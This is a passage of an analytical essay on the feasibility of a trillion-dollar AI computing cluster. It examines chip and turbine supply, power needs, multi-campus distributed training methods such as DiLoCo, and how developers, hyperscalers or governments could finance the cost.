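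The same report projects that installed computing will keep growing 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the world would add 1.3 times its current capacity in the next twelve months, and the cluster would take at least half of that addition. The share is higher when measured by spending, since a trillion dollars is 86% of the top of Bank of America's forecast for the large cloud companies' total capital spending in 2027. No buyer could get that many chips in one year without stopping nearly everyone else's expansion.

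A cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents would take a much smaller share of the new computing added in 2030, about a fifth if growth continued at 2.3-fold a year. Bye thought it realistic for one company to get 20% of the available chips. But all the new chips would need power too, so growth may well slow before then.

Making an AI chip takes three main steps, each with its own capacity limit. A factory, or fab, prints the processors on silicon wafers. Separate factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds the processors data fast enough to keep them busy. Advanced packaging then joins the processors to stacks of this memory.

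Chip fabs had room to make many more AI chips in 2024. Aschenbrenner estimated that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could process about 400,000 advanced wafers a month, with about 35 H100s on each. At that rate, 28 million H100s would take two months of its output. A single new fab, which he estimated would cost about $20 billion, could make them in eight months. AI used less than a tenth of TSMC's advanced capacity when he wrote, so AI buyers could take much more of it from phones and other products. He expected AI to need about a quarter of that capacity in 2026 and all of it around 2028, so much of this room for growth may soon be gone.

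Packaging and memory have less slack because fewer other products use them. Aschenbrenner called them the main short-term limit on AI chips but thought they would be comparatively easy to expand, since TSMC was already building new packaging plants from scratch. Bye is less optimistic, saying that both need expensive factories and highly skilled workers, which makes fast growth difficult. Computing power at the largest site has since kept doubling every seven months, which somewhat supports Aschenbrenner's view. But factories that can keep up with steady growth might not be able to supply one buyer who wants a year's output at once.

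### What a national effort could assemble

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Epoch AI, July 2025), Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power the United States could gather by the end of 2027 if the government pooled private AI resources and spent on the scale of the Apollo programme. They arrived at 27 million H100-equivalents drawing 7.4 gigawatts, enough for a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP. That run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training run and come about two years ahead of the trend. They were not predicting that such a project would happen.

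The spending was $244 billion a year for three years, or $732 billion, so this is close to being a trillion-dollar cluster. One of their two estimates goes from money to computing:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP

Hardware gets 80% of the money. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30% more computing power than it did the year before. The next factor is the computing power a dollar buys when spent on H100s, and 8.64 million seconds is 100 days. The 0.4 is utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical maximum arithmetic that it achieves in a real training run. The final 2 accounts for chips working twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers used in the per-dollar figure.

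The other estimate is based on projected Nvidia sales in the United States. About $99 billion of hardware already in place, plus around $230 billion a year, comes to 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho say these would perform about 3×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Using the formula's utilisation and number format gives a result closer to 1.8×10²⁹ FLOP, which better matches their headline figure.

Their power figure is much less reliable. They start from a server with eight H100s that draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and add 10% for cooling and losses. At that rate, 27 million chips would need 38 gigawatts. They assume that chips do 40% more computing per watt each year, which roughly halves the need to 18.5 gigawatts. Then they multiply by the utilisation of 0.4 and get 7.4 gigawatts.

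That last step looks like a mistake. Utilisation belongs in the computing formula because a chip at 40% utilisation does only 40% of the arithmetic it could, but its power use doesn't necessarily fall to 40% as well. Much of the lost time goes on moving data or waiting for other chips, and the hardware draws power while it waits. Aschenbrenner notes that data centres run continuously at close to maximum power. Servers usually draw somewhat less than their rated power, so the right answer may be a little under 18.5 gigawatts, but it is far above 7.4.

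Colossus 2 uses about 845 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, which supports the higher figure. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 23 gigawatts, not counting cooling. If next year's chips did 40% more computing per watt and filled the whole cluster, it would still need 16 gigawatts.

The correction from 7.4 to 18.5 gigawatts undermines Berg and Ho's conclusion that chips would run short before power. They found 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants planned for 2027, which is enough for the original figure but less than half of the corrected one. They also suggested enlarging the planned power supply at Abilene or at Homer City, Pennsylvania, by requisitioning electricity from nearby plants. They thought this would take around 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, but for 18.5 gigawatts it would take about 10% or 29%. They priced the gas plants at about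 $8 billion, whereas 18.5 gigawatts would cost $67 billion at Ohio's prices.

No national project has begun, so the estimate has not been tested directly, but the evidence so far supports the part about chips. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers probably have around 15 million H100-equivalents, and at 2.3-fold growth a year they would pass 27 million before the end of 2027. But Colossus 2 has only 5% of that 27 million, and the planned Cedar Rapids campus would have less than 9%, so a government that wanted one enormous training run by then would have to link existing sites, however much it was willing to pay.

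Berg and Ho raise other objections themselves. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project, but it would also cut off the chips. Developers would also need trial runs at intermediate sizes before trusting a run hundreds of times larger than any before it, and extra chips wouldn't shorten those trials.

### How fast the sites go up

The buildings take less time than the power plants. The first Colossus cluster took just over four months to build, and Berg and Ho say that people in the industry usually consider 16 months very impressive for a similar project. Colossus 2, begun in early 2025, took roughly 15 months to pass one gigawatt of facility power. Abilene has been slower. Construction began there in mid-2024, and the site had reached only about one gigawatt by the end of November 2026.

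These durations are approximate. Epoch AI dates the start of a site from visible land clearing or permits. Because images and filings arrive at intervals, a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts when the records first show that it has reached 1 gigawatt. If Epoch AI has no better evidence of when a building began operating, it assumes 150 days after the roof was finished.

Going from one gigawatt to 23 would probably take much longer. The Ohio campus is due to add an average of 1.8 gigawatts a year between 2028 and 2032. At that pace, a site would take more than twelve years after its first phase to reach 23 gigawatts. A government official told WCPO that the first phase of the Ohio power plant will generate about 6 gigawatts (*Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). The pace may therefore depend on how quickly builders can add data halls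 as well as on power.

More crews could work in parallel if the builder could hire enough workers. Epoch AI expects the world's AI power demand to grow about 1.6-fold a year, which would add about 21 gigawatts to the current 36 in the next year. Building one trillion-dollar cluster in a year would therefore take about as many electricians, pipefitters and engineers as all the AI data centres now being built worldwide. Spreading the work over four or five years would reduce that to a more manageable quarter or fifth as many.

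### Money and priority orders

For a cluster ordered now, turbines are the scarcest input. GE Vernova plans to raise its output by half between 2026 and 2030, about 11% a year, while total AI computing capacity more than doubles every year. Chips would be nearly as scarce for a cluster due in 2027, but waiting until 2030 would ease the chip shortage far more than the turbine shortage.

Even a buyer willing to pay far more could not get many extra turbines before 2029. Such a buyer could get a large place in the queue, as SoftBank did with its 13 gigawatts. A large binding order could also make expansion more likely, since an analyst quoted by Jaffe thinks GE Vernova's growth to 30 gigawatts a year depends on securing future orders. But Strazik says the company doesn't need more capital to meet current demand. It expects to install about 80% of the equipment for the expansion by the end of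 2027, and new machines take another six to twelve months to reach their planned output.

A government could move the cluster up the queue. Berg and Ho point to the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Officials used it over 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and the Manhattan Project had a similar power. If GE Vernova made turbines only for the cluster from the start of 2027, it could supply 30 gigawatts by about mid-2028. That would displace about 100 customers in 25 countries, only a fifth of them data-centre operators, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. If the government took a third of the output, the last turbines would arrive around 2030, and builders would finish the plants a year or two later.

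The Act gives the US government less control over chips. The government can tell an American company whose order to fill first, but TSMC's main fabs are in Taiwan and most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea, so the government would need those countries' cooperation. It could give the cluster priority for chips that Nvidia has already bought. The site would also need trained electricians and new pipelines, which a priority order can't provide, so even if every turbine were delivered by 2028, a single 30-gigawatt site would be unlikely to run at full power before the early 2030s.

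## Would it have to be in one place?

A trillion-dollar cluster would not have to be in one place. Its owner could train one model across a few dozen campuses linked by dedicated fibre, and would probably lose no more than about 5% of the training speed. Developers still prefer a single site because it is simpler to run, but a site with 23 gigawatts of IT power may not be available.

### Why distance slows training

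At each training step, the chips use a batch of data to calculate how to adjust the model's parameters. The list of adjustments, called a gradient, contains one number for each parameter.

The simplest way to use many chips at once is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way. They can't start the next step until the average arrives, so any delay leaves all the chips waiting.

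The length of the wait depends on bandwidth and delay. Bandwidth is the number of bits a link carries per second, and adding fibre increases it. Delay comes from distance. A signal in ordinary fibre takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, and adding cables does not reduce that time.

Large models also require work to be split more finely, with chips sharing a single multiplication or passing results from one layer to the next. These chips exchange data many times within a training step, so developers keep them on one site's local network. Only gradients have to travel between sites. In a three-stage method Nvidia describes, the chips at each site add up their gradients, the sites exchange the totals, and each site distributes the result to its chips. The link between sites therefore carries one gradient for the whole site instead of one for every group of chips.

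### A worked example

Suppose two sites are training a model with one trillion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at every step. The table shows how long that takes over different links. The last column gives the shortest step that would keep the slowdown to 5%, assuming the sites send nothing until they have finished computing.

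| Link | Capacity per second | Time to send the gradient | Shortest step for a 5% slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home internet upload | 60 megabits | 3 days | 2 months |
| Business internet | 10 gigabits | 27 minutes | 9 hours |
| One channel in a fibre | 800 gigabits | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |
| One fibre pair with 64 channels | 51 terabits | 0.3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| MAREA, a whole transatlantic cable | 200 terabits | 0.08 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

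If a step is shorter than the time in the third column, the chips spend more time waiting than computing.

Developers can make each step longer by using a bigger batch, but beyond a certain size the extra data hardly improves the gradient. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 steps to train, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Finishing that many steps in 100 days allows 37 seconds for each. On the same schedule, our trillion-parameter model would train 54% more slowly over a single fibre channel and less than 1% more slowly over a fibre pair. Over business internet, sending the gradients would take 12 years.

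### Fibre between campuses

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out what a 10-gigawatt training run would need if it were spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the sites. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, using 5×10²⁸ FLOP over 100 days. The scenario covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, because that stage is the hardest to spread out.

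Such a run would take about 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds each, which leaves 250 milliseconds for exchanging gradients. Sending the gradients would take 190 milliseconds over links of 6 petabits per second, equivalent to 30 MAREA cables, and the trip around the ring would add 24 milliseconds. The run would therefore take at most five days longer than at one site. The delay should be smaller in practice, since sites can start sending part of the gradient while they compute the rest.

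Epoch AI put the cost of the network at $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks of chips. The $410 million figure looks too low because it leaves out the transceivers that send and receive the light, and the ring would need roughly 345,000 of them. But even if each transceiver cost $10,000, the whole network would cost less than 2% as much as the buildings and chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

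A trillion-dollar cluster would have about three times the IT power of the one in the study. If the model and its training data grew in proportion to each other, the model would be about 1.7 times larger and each training step somewhat shorter, so the links would need roughly two and a half times the bandwidth. That bandwidth would still cost little compared with the cluster's trillion-dollar budget.

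In May 2025 Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, first in one data centre and then in two about 1,000 kilometres apart. The split run was over 96% as fast. The test is good evidence that the method works, but little evidence that it would work at the scale of a trillion-dollar cluster, which would have around 10 million chips if it used those now at Colossus 2.

The largest known link between campuses connects Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any one facility, and reports over 120,000 new fibre miles across the country in a year. Some of the cable is new and some is repurposed, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. A Microsoft manager quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first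 "AI superfactory"* describes a network of sites supporting one job, but this describes the system's purpose and doesn't measure how efficiently it trains. Google DeepMind has also trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI.

### Exchanging updates less often

Developers can also save bandwidth by exchanging updates less often. With DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method from 2023, each site trains alone for a set number of steps, H, which might be 30 or 500. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences:

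Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

M is the number of sites, θ_old is the set of parameters they all started from, and θ_m is the set of parameters at site m after H steps. The sites treat Δ as a gradient, add momentum from earlier exchanges, and all restart from the same new parameters. Total traffic falls by a factor of H, but it still comes in bursts. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads the traffic out by sending the parameters in fragments while the chips keep computing.

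The drawback is that the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty kept growing at that rate, using 23 sites would be equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 1.8, and a trillion-dollar cluster would train like one worth about $540 billion. An owner facing a loss that large would do better to pay for the fibre.

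Newer results suggest that the loss may be much smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which no site waits for the others. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way on eight groups of chips averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training. Results got slightly worse with 16 groups, at least for a small model. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, so the loss for them is still unknown.

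In a simulation of eight data centres training a 5-billion-parameter model, ordinary training needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, and the new method needed 0.84. Exchanging data less often, and doing so while the chips compute, reduced the requirement by a factor of 60, and compression reduced it by a further factor of four. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 170 gigabits per second with the new method, roughly a fifth of the capacity of one fibre channel.

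The Google team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), which announced the work, says this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The paper itself calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because the team had not given the conventional version the extra bandwidth that a serious project would reserve for it. The team's method ran at about the same speed across the four regions as it did inside one data centre, which is a more useful comparison.

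Chip failures may matter more than bandwidth for a cluster this large. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, a rate they call aggressive. Ordinary training spent 58% of the cluster's time on useful work, even when it could drop failed parts and continue. Splitting the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88%. If chips failed at the same rate in a cluster of 10 million, one would fail every three seconds. The owner of a single campus might therefore split its chips into loosely connected groups anyway, and would then lose much of the benefit of having them side by side.

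Slow or failing sites were a weakness of the original DiLoCo too. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* handles them differently, by using approximate agreement between sites instead of waiting for an exact average, but its tests stop at about a billion parameters.

### Sending fewer bits

Sites can compress each exchange by rounding the numbers they send or by sending only the largest ones. In the Google tests, rounding from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

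*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless used 2 bits per value to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Each participant sent only the 64 largest numbers from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits per block instead of the 131,072 needed to send all of them at 32 bits each, a 146-fold reduction. Participants also kept a running record of what they had left out and added it to later updates, which is probably why such heavy rounding did so little damage.

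They exchanged updates every 30 steps, or 20 minutes of computing, and each exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet in 2024, was about 82%. The Covenant model scored roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much data.

But each round used updates from at most 20 participants, most of which had eight chips or a few more. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest internet training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. The compute used in these runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. They would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but Epoch AI doubts that such projects could gather enough chips this decade. Someone with a trillion dollars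 would have little reason to train this way, since dedicated fibre costs little by comparison.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Pretraining matters less to this question than it used to, because developers now use much of their compute for reinforcement learning and inference. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training chips adjust the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. The copies don't need to communicate with each other, and they can keep working with parameters that are two to five steps out of date, so a slow link doesn't have to stop them.

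INTELLECT-2, another internet project, used over 800 machines to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. These machines did four times as much computing as the ones that adjusted the parameters. For a trillion-parameter model, new parameters would take 20 seconds to arrive over one fibre channel, and copies of the model could keep generating attempts in the meantime.

Distance matters even less for inference. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York and about four times as long to reach Tokyo, while a model needs around 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Self-driving cars and video games may need faster responses. An owner could therefore put pretraining on a few well-connected campuses and spread the other chips widely. But every site running the model normally needs a copy of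 the weights, so the owner would have more places to guard.

### One campus or many

A single campus has technical advantages. It has fewer links that can break, and it makes scheduling work and saving progress easier. It can also run any training method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that don't. If someone discovered a better training method that required constant communication, the owner of scattered campuses might be unable to use it.

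The main reason to use several campuses is electricity supply. Epoch AI reports that US grid connection requests above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process and that even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Utilities may also prefer several smaller customers to a huge one that could go bankrupt. Epoch AI expects developers to choose the largest single sites they can get, but to spread clusters above 10 gigawatts over sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

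That change may come sooner than Epoch AI expected. In November 2025 it thought single-site training would probably remain normal for two years. By then, it reasoned, the largest run would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and Microsoft's Wisconsin campus would have twice as many. But the Wisconsin campus has been delayed and Cedar Rapids has been scaled back, so there may be no site with 2.5 million by then. Unless developers let training runs last longer, the biggest ones may soon need more than one site.

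### One owner with many sites

A trillion-dollar system could be split across about 18 campuses the size Colossus 2 is today, or three the size of the one planned in Ohio. Its owner would then not have to wait until 2033 or 2034 for a single site, but would still face the turbine shortage.

Spreading the machines across sites would not by itself spread out control. In Google's system, the syncer holds the official version of the model, and every site overwrites its own parameters with what the syncer sends. Whoever runs the syncer can exclude a site from the training run by giving its updates no weight. A host government or landlord that seized the site would still get its chips and its latest copy of the model, but the site would no longer affect the shared model.

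An owner can also share the machines without giving up control. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's linked campuses serve OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own AI researchers and Copilot products. Even the Covenant project, which let anyone join and had at least 70 participants, used a validator to score participants' updates and choose which went into the model.

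## Who could pay for it?

A trillion-dollar cluster would cost roughly $195 billion a year to own and run. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the two largest specialist AI developers, takes in that much, and even Amazon's operations bring in less cash. The US government could afford it, and so could a group of large technology companies if lenders and suppliers shared the risk. A single AI developer might be able to afford it around 2029, but only if its revenue doubled every year until then.

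### The yearly bill

The yearly cost depends mostly on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch AI models a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of IT power and puts its cost at $8.5 billion a year. To turn a purchase price into a yearly charge, it multiplies the price by a capital recovery factor:

CRF = r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here r is the yearly return investors require and n is the asset's life in years. At a 10% return, $100 of chips must bring in about $40 a year if they last three years, but $21 if they last seven. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings.

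With those factors, the $26 billion of IT equipment and $12 billion of buildings for each gigawatt come to $7.8 billion a year, more than 90% of the total annual cost. Electricity adds only about $0.6 billion a year.

At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion per gigawatt, 23 gigawatts would cost about $195 billion a year. If the IT equipment lasted three years, the figure would rise to $13 billion per gigawatt and the total to about $300 billion. If it lasted seven years, the total would be about $160 billion.

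These totals combine two models. The 23 gigawatts comes from construction prices that include the cluster's own power plants, whereas the yearly model assumes that the site buys all its electricity from the grid. The mismatch matters little because an owner with its own plants would avoid an electricity bill of about $14 billion a year but take on a similar yearly charge for the $108 billion of plants, and would also have to buy gas.

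Nobody knows how long the chips will stay worth running. *Tracking Trillions*, an analysis by Lee and Greenbaum (2026) for the bank Goldman Sachs, gives the usual estimate as four to six years. Nvidia now releases a much better generation every year, which pushes owners to replace chips early. But rents for older Nvidia chips are still high enough to suggest a useful life of five or six years or more. Lee and Greenbaum caution that the current shortage of computing power may be keeping those rents high.

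### Revenue and cash

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances in late 2026 before selling shares to the public. It had $33.2 billion of revenue in the nine months to the end of September, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). About $17 billion of that came in the last three months, a pace of $68 billion a year. The figures are interim and probably unaudited.

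OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). OpenAI is growing fast, so that figure is dated, but even if its revenue now matches Anthropic's, the two companies together would take in about $135 billion a year, well short of the cluster's cost.

They also have other costs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, and made an operating loss of $693 million. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A company that spent the same 55% on computing would need about $355 billion a year in revenue to cover the cluster's annual cost, roughly five times Anthropic's latest annual rate. Anthropic would reach that level in early 2029 if its revenue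 doubled every year, and in autumn 2030 if it grew by half every year. Its revenue has recently grown much faster than either, by about 45% in the third quarter alone.

AI developers are already signing contracts on this scale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion and estimates that its five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That annual figure is more than half the yearly cost of a trillion-dollar cluster. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* counts over $500 billion in commitments to six partners over a decade, and reports that many parts of the agreements can't be cancelled or require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the machines. OpenAI plans to spend $750 billion by 2030, which averages $150 billion a year if the plan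 covers the five years from 2026.

The largest technology companies have more cash, but they are already spending it. Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), and only $1.2 billion was left after capital spending. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex vs cash flow* reports that the combined operating cash flow of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing by 23% a year and their capital spending by 70%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though Microsoft's own spending would not overtake its cash flow until 2028. All five are still profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its life.

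Together, these companies could buy a trillion-dollar cluster without spending more than analysts already expect. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows forecasts of $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, or about $4.6 trillion in all. The cluster would take 22% of that. But each company would have to divert about a fifth of its planned spending to a machine it would share with competitors.

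### Borrowing against future rent

A company that runs short of cash can sell shares, borrow, or rent machines that someone else has borrowed to buy. FactSet (2026) reports that the five large companies have turned to all three. Alphabet raised $85 billion from new shares, and Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Raising a trillion dollars would take about a dozen listings of that size. Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so with the new money it could pay the cluster's costs for about a year.

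Most of the money would therefore have to come from lenders, who have little evidence about how a young AI company would cope with a bad year. To reassure them, suppliers have begun to guarantee part of their customers' debts.

One example is Anthropic's lease of Google-designed chips. A company created for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt never greatly exceeds the collateral. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips go into use, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, though its exposure is reportedly capped at $29 billion.

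The debt has three parts. The first $6 billion pays one percentage point more than US government bonds, the next $24 billion pays 5.75%, and the last $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Lenders of the last part have no guarantee from Broadcom and are repaid only after the others, so they get 2.75 points more than lenders of the second part. An extra 2.75 points on a trillion dollars of debt would cost $27.5 billion a year.

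Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data centres that Anthropic will use, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent. Epoch AI concludes from these deals that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. The deals are good evidence that clusters of a few gigawatts can be financed, but a trillion-dollar cluster would need 29 loans the size of the equipment deal, and guarantors with enough money to back them all. Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the programme, so investors lent more than five times its yearly revenue. At that ratio, a company would need about $180 billion of yearly revenue to borrow a trillion dollars.

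### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

The Ohio campus has the largest supplier guarantee so far. Its owner, SB Energy, must pay for buildings and power plants years before OpenAI's rent covers them. Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026) reports that SB Energy had not settled its financing plan in August 2026, but people with knowledge of the talks expected it to raise equity first, then project loans and perhaps bonds.

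Nvidia considered guaranteeing roughly $250 billion, according to reports cited in Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026). It settled on a maximum of $105 billion, for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*, sets out the terms. Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or otherwise fails to make its payments. SB Energy would then look for another tenant or a buyer. If it recovered less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia would generally pay the difference:

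Nvidia's payment = guaranteed minimum value − amount recovered

If the minimum for the affected leases were $60 billion and SB Energy recovered $35 billion, Nvidia would pay the $25 billion difference, and OpenAI would owe Nvidia that amount. Nvidia could also take over the lease. The guarantee starts with each lease and can last 20 years, but it ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.

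The guaranteed minimum consists of data-centre, power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. It excludes the chips, the most expensive part. Each generation of equipment at the site should cost well over $105 billion, so whoever finances the equipment may risk more than Nvidia does under the guarantee.

Nvidia's cap on its guarantee comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt. On the same terms, a 23-gigawatt cluster would need a guarantee of about $570 billion, more than twice what Nvidia considered before it cut the amount. Several suppliers would probably have to share the guarantee, or a government would have to provide it.

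### If demand falls short

If customers bought less AI than expected, the developer's shareholders would lose money first, followed by lenders and guarantors in an order set by their contracts. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion of the equipment debt outstanding, and the chips sold for 40% of that, or $13.8 billion. The lenders with first claim would receive all the sale proceeds, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $16.2 billion they were owed. The other lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion.

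In Ohio, SB Energy would bear any loss above Nvidia's cap or outside the guarantee's terms. According to Data Center Frontier, the utility AEP says the campus's customer will pay for the new transmission lines, so local electricity customers should have some protection.

Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* argues that another tenant could easily take the site if OpenAI left, because so many companies use Nvidia chips. This is plausible if OpenAI fails alone. If the whole industry has built too much, SB Energy would be looking for a tenant when few companies wanted more computing. Lenders would most need Nvidia's guarantee then, but it would be worth less because Nvidia would owe the money just as its own sales were falling.

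Suppliers' investments in their customers make this problem worse. Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. If Anthropic failed, Amazon and Google would each lose an investment and a major customer at once. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that the Ohio deal is likely to revive fears of a "circular" bubble that could threaten the wider financial system. Nvidia denies that the arrangement is circular, since OpenAI will pay the rent, but Nvidia's guarantee matters only if OpenAI can't pay.

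### Railways, fibre and Apollo

A trillion dollars spread over five years would be $200 billion a year, or about 0.65% of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. Earlier programmes reached similar or much larger shares of GDP. In the table, the railway figure is a share of British GDP and the others are shares of US GDP.

| Programme | Yearly spending as a share of GDP | How long the assets lasted |
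| --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% at its peak | The Oak Ridge site enriched uranium until 1985 |
| Apollo programme | 0.4–0.8% at its peak | NASA and SpaceX still use its launch pads |
| Telecoms boom, 1996–2001 | about 1% | Fibre cables last for decades |
| British railway boom, 1841–1850 | about 4% | Trains still run on many of the lines |
| AI infrastructure, early 2026 | 1.4% | Chips 4–6 years, buildings about 20 |
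| Trillion-dollar cluster | about 0.65% for five years | The same |

Most of the historical spending figures come from Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, which puts the Manhattan Project and Apollo at 0.4% of GDP each. Berg and Ho's Apollo-scale budget of $244 billion a year implies about 0.8%, probably because only one of the two Apollo figures includes the rest of NASA's spending at the time. Aschenbrenner puts the telecoms boom at nearly $1 trillion in today's money, or about 1% a year of a much smaller economy. Railway investment came to about 40% of British GDP over the decade. The 2026 figure for AI infrastructure comes from Epoch AI, which puts it at double its share of GDP before the AI boom.

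The cluster would therefore not be an unprecedented burden on the economy, but much of it would wear out unusually fast. About $600 billion of the trillion would go on servers and networking. Many investors in railways and fibre lost money, but later owners could still use the lines and cables decades afterwards. Someone who bought a failed cluster after six years would get usable buildings and power plants, but the chips would be outdated. Keeping the cluster up to date would require another $100–150 billion a year for new chips.

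### Overruns and delays

Very large construction projects often cost more than planned, and a trillion-dollar cluster would too if recent price rises continue. Lee and Greenbaum report that traditional cloud data centres cost about $10 million per megawatt, while the next generation of AI data centres increasingly costs $15–20 million. At $20 million per megawatt, the buildings for 23 gigawatts would cost $460 billion, instead of $276 billion at Epoch AI's prices. That would add about 18% to the cluster's total cost and $24 billion to its yearly cost.

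The buildings may not last 20 years either. According to Lee and Greenbaum, developers are finding that some data centres designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the newest chips. An owner might have to rebuild the halls well before repaying the loans on them.

Delay could cost the owner more than higher building prices would. If $600 billion of servers and networking equipment stood idle for a year waiting for turbines, the owner would lose about $144 billion at Epoch AI's rate. Careful owners would avoid most of this loss by ordering chips in stages, as the lenders in the Anthropic deal require. Lee and Greenbaum expect bottlenecks to slow the AI build-out without making it much smaller. But they warn that if enough projects stalled at once, investors might doubt the demand for AI and stop funding new sites.

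### Could office work repay it?

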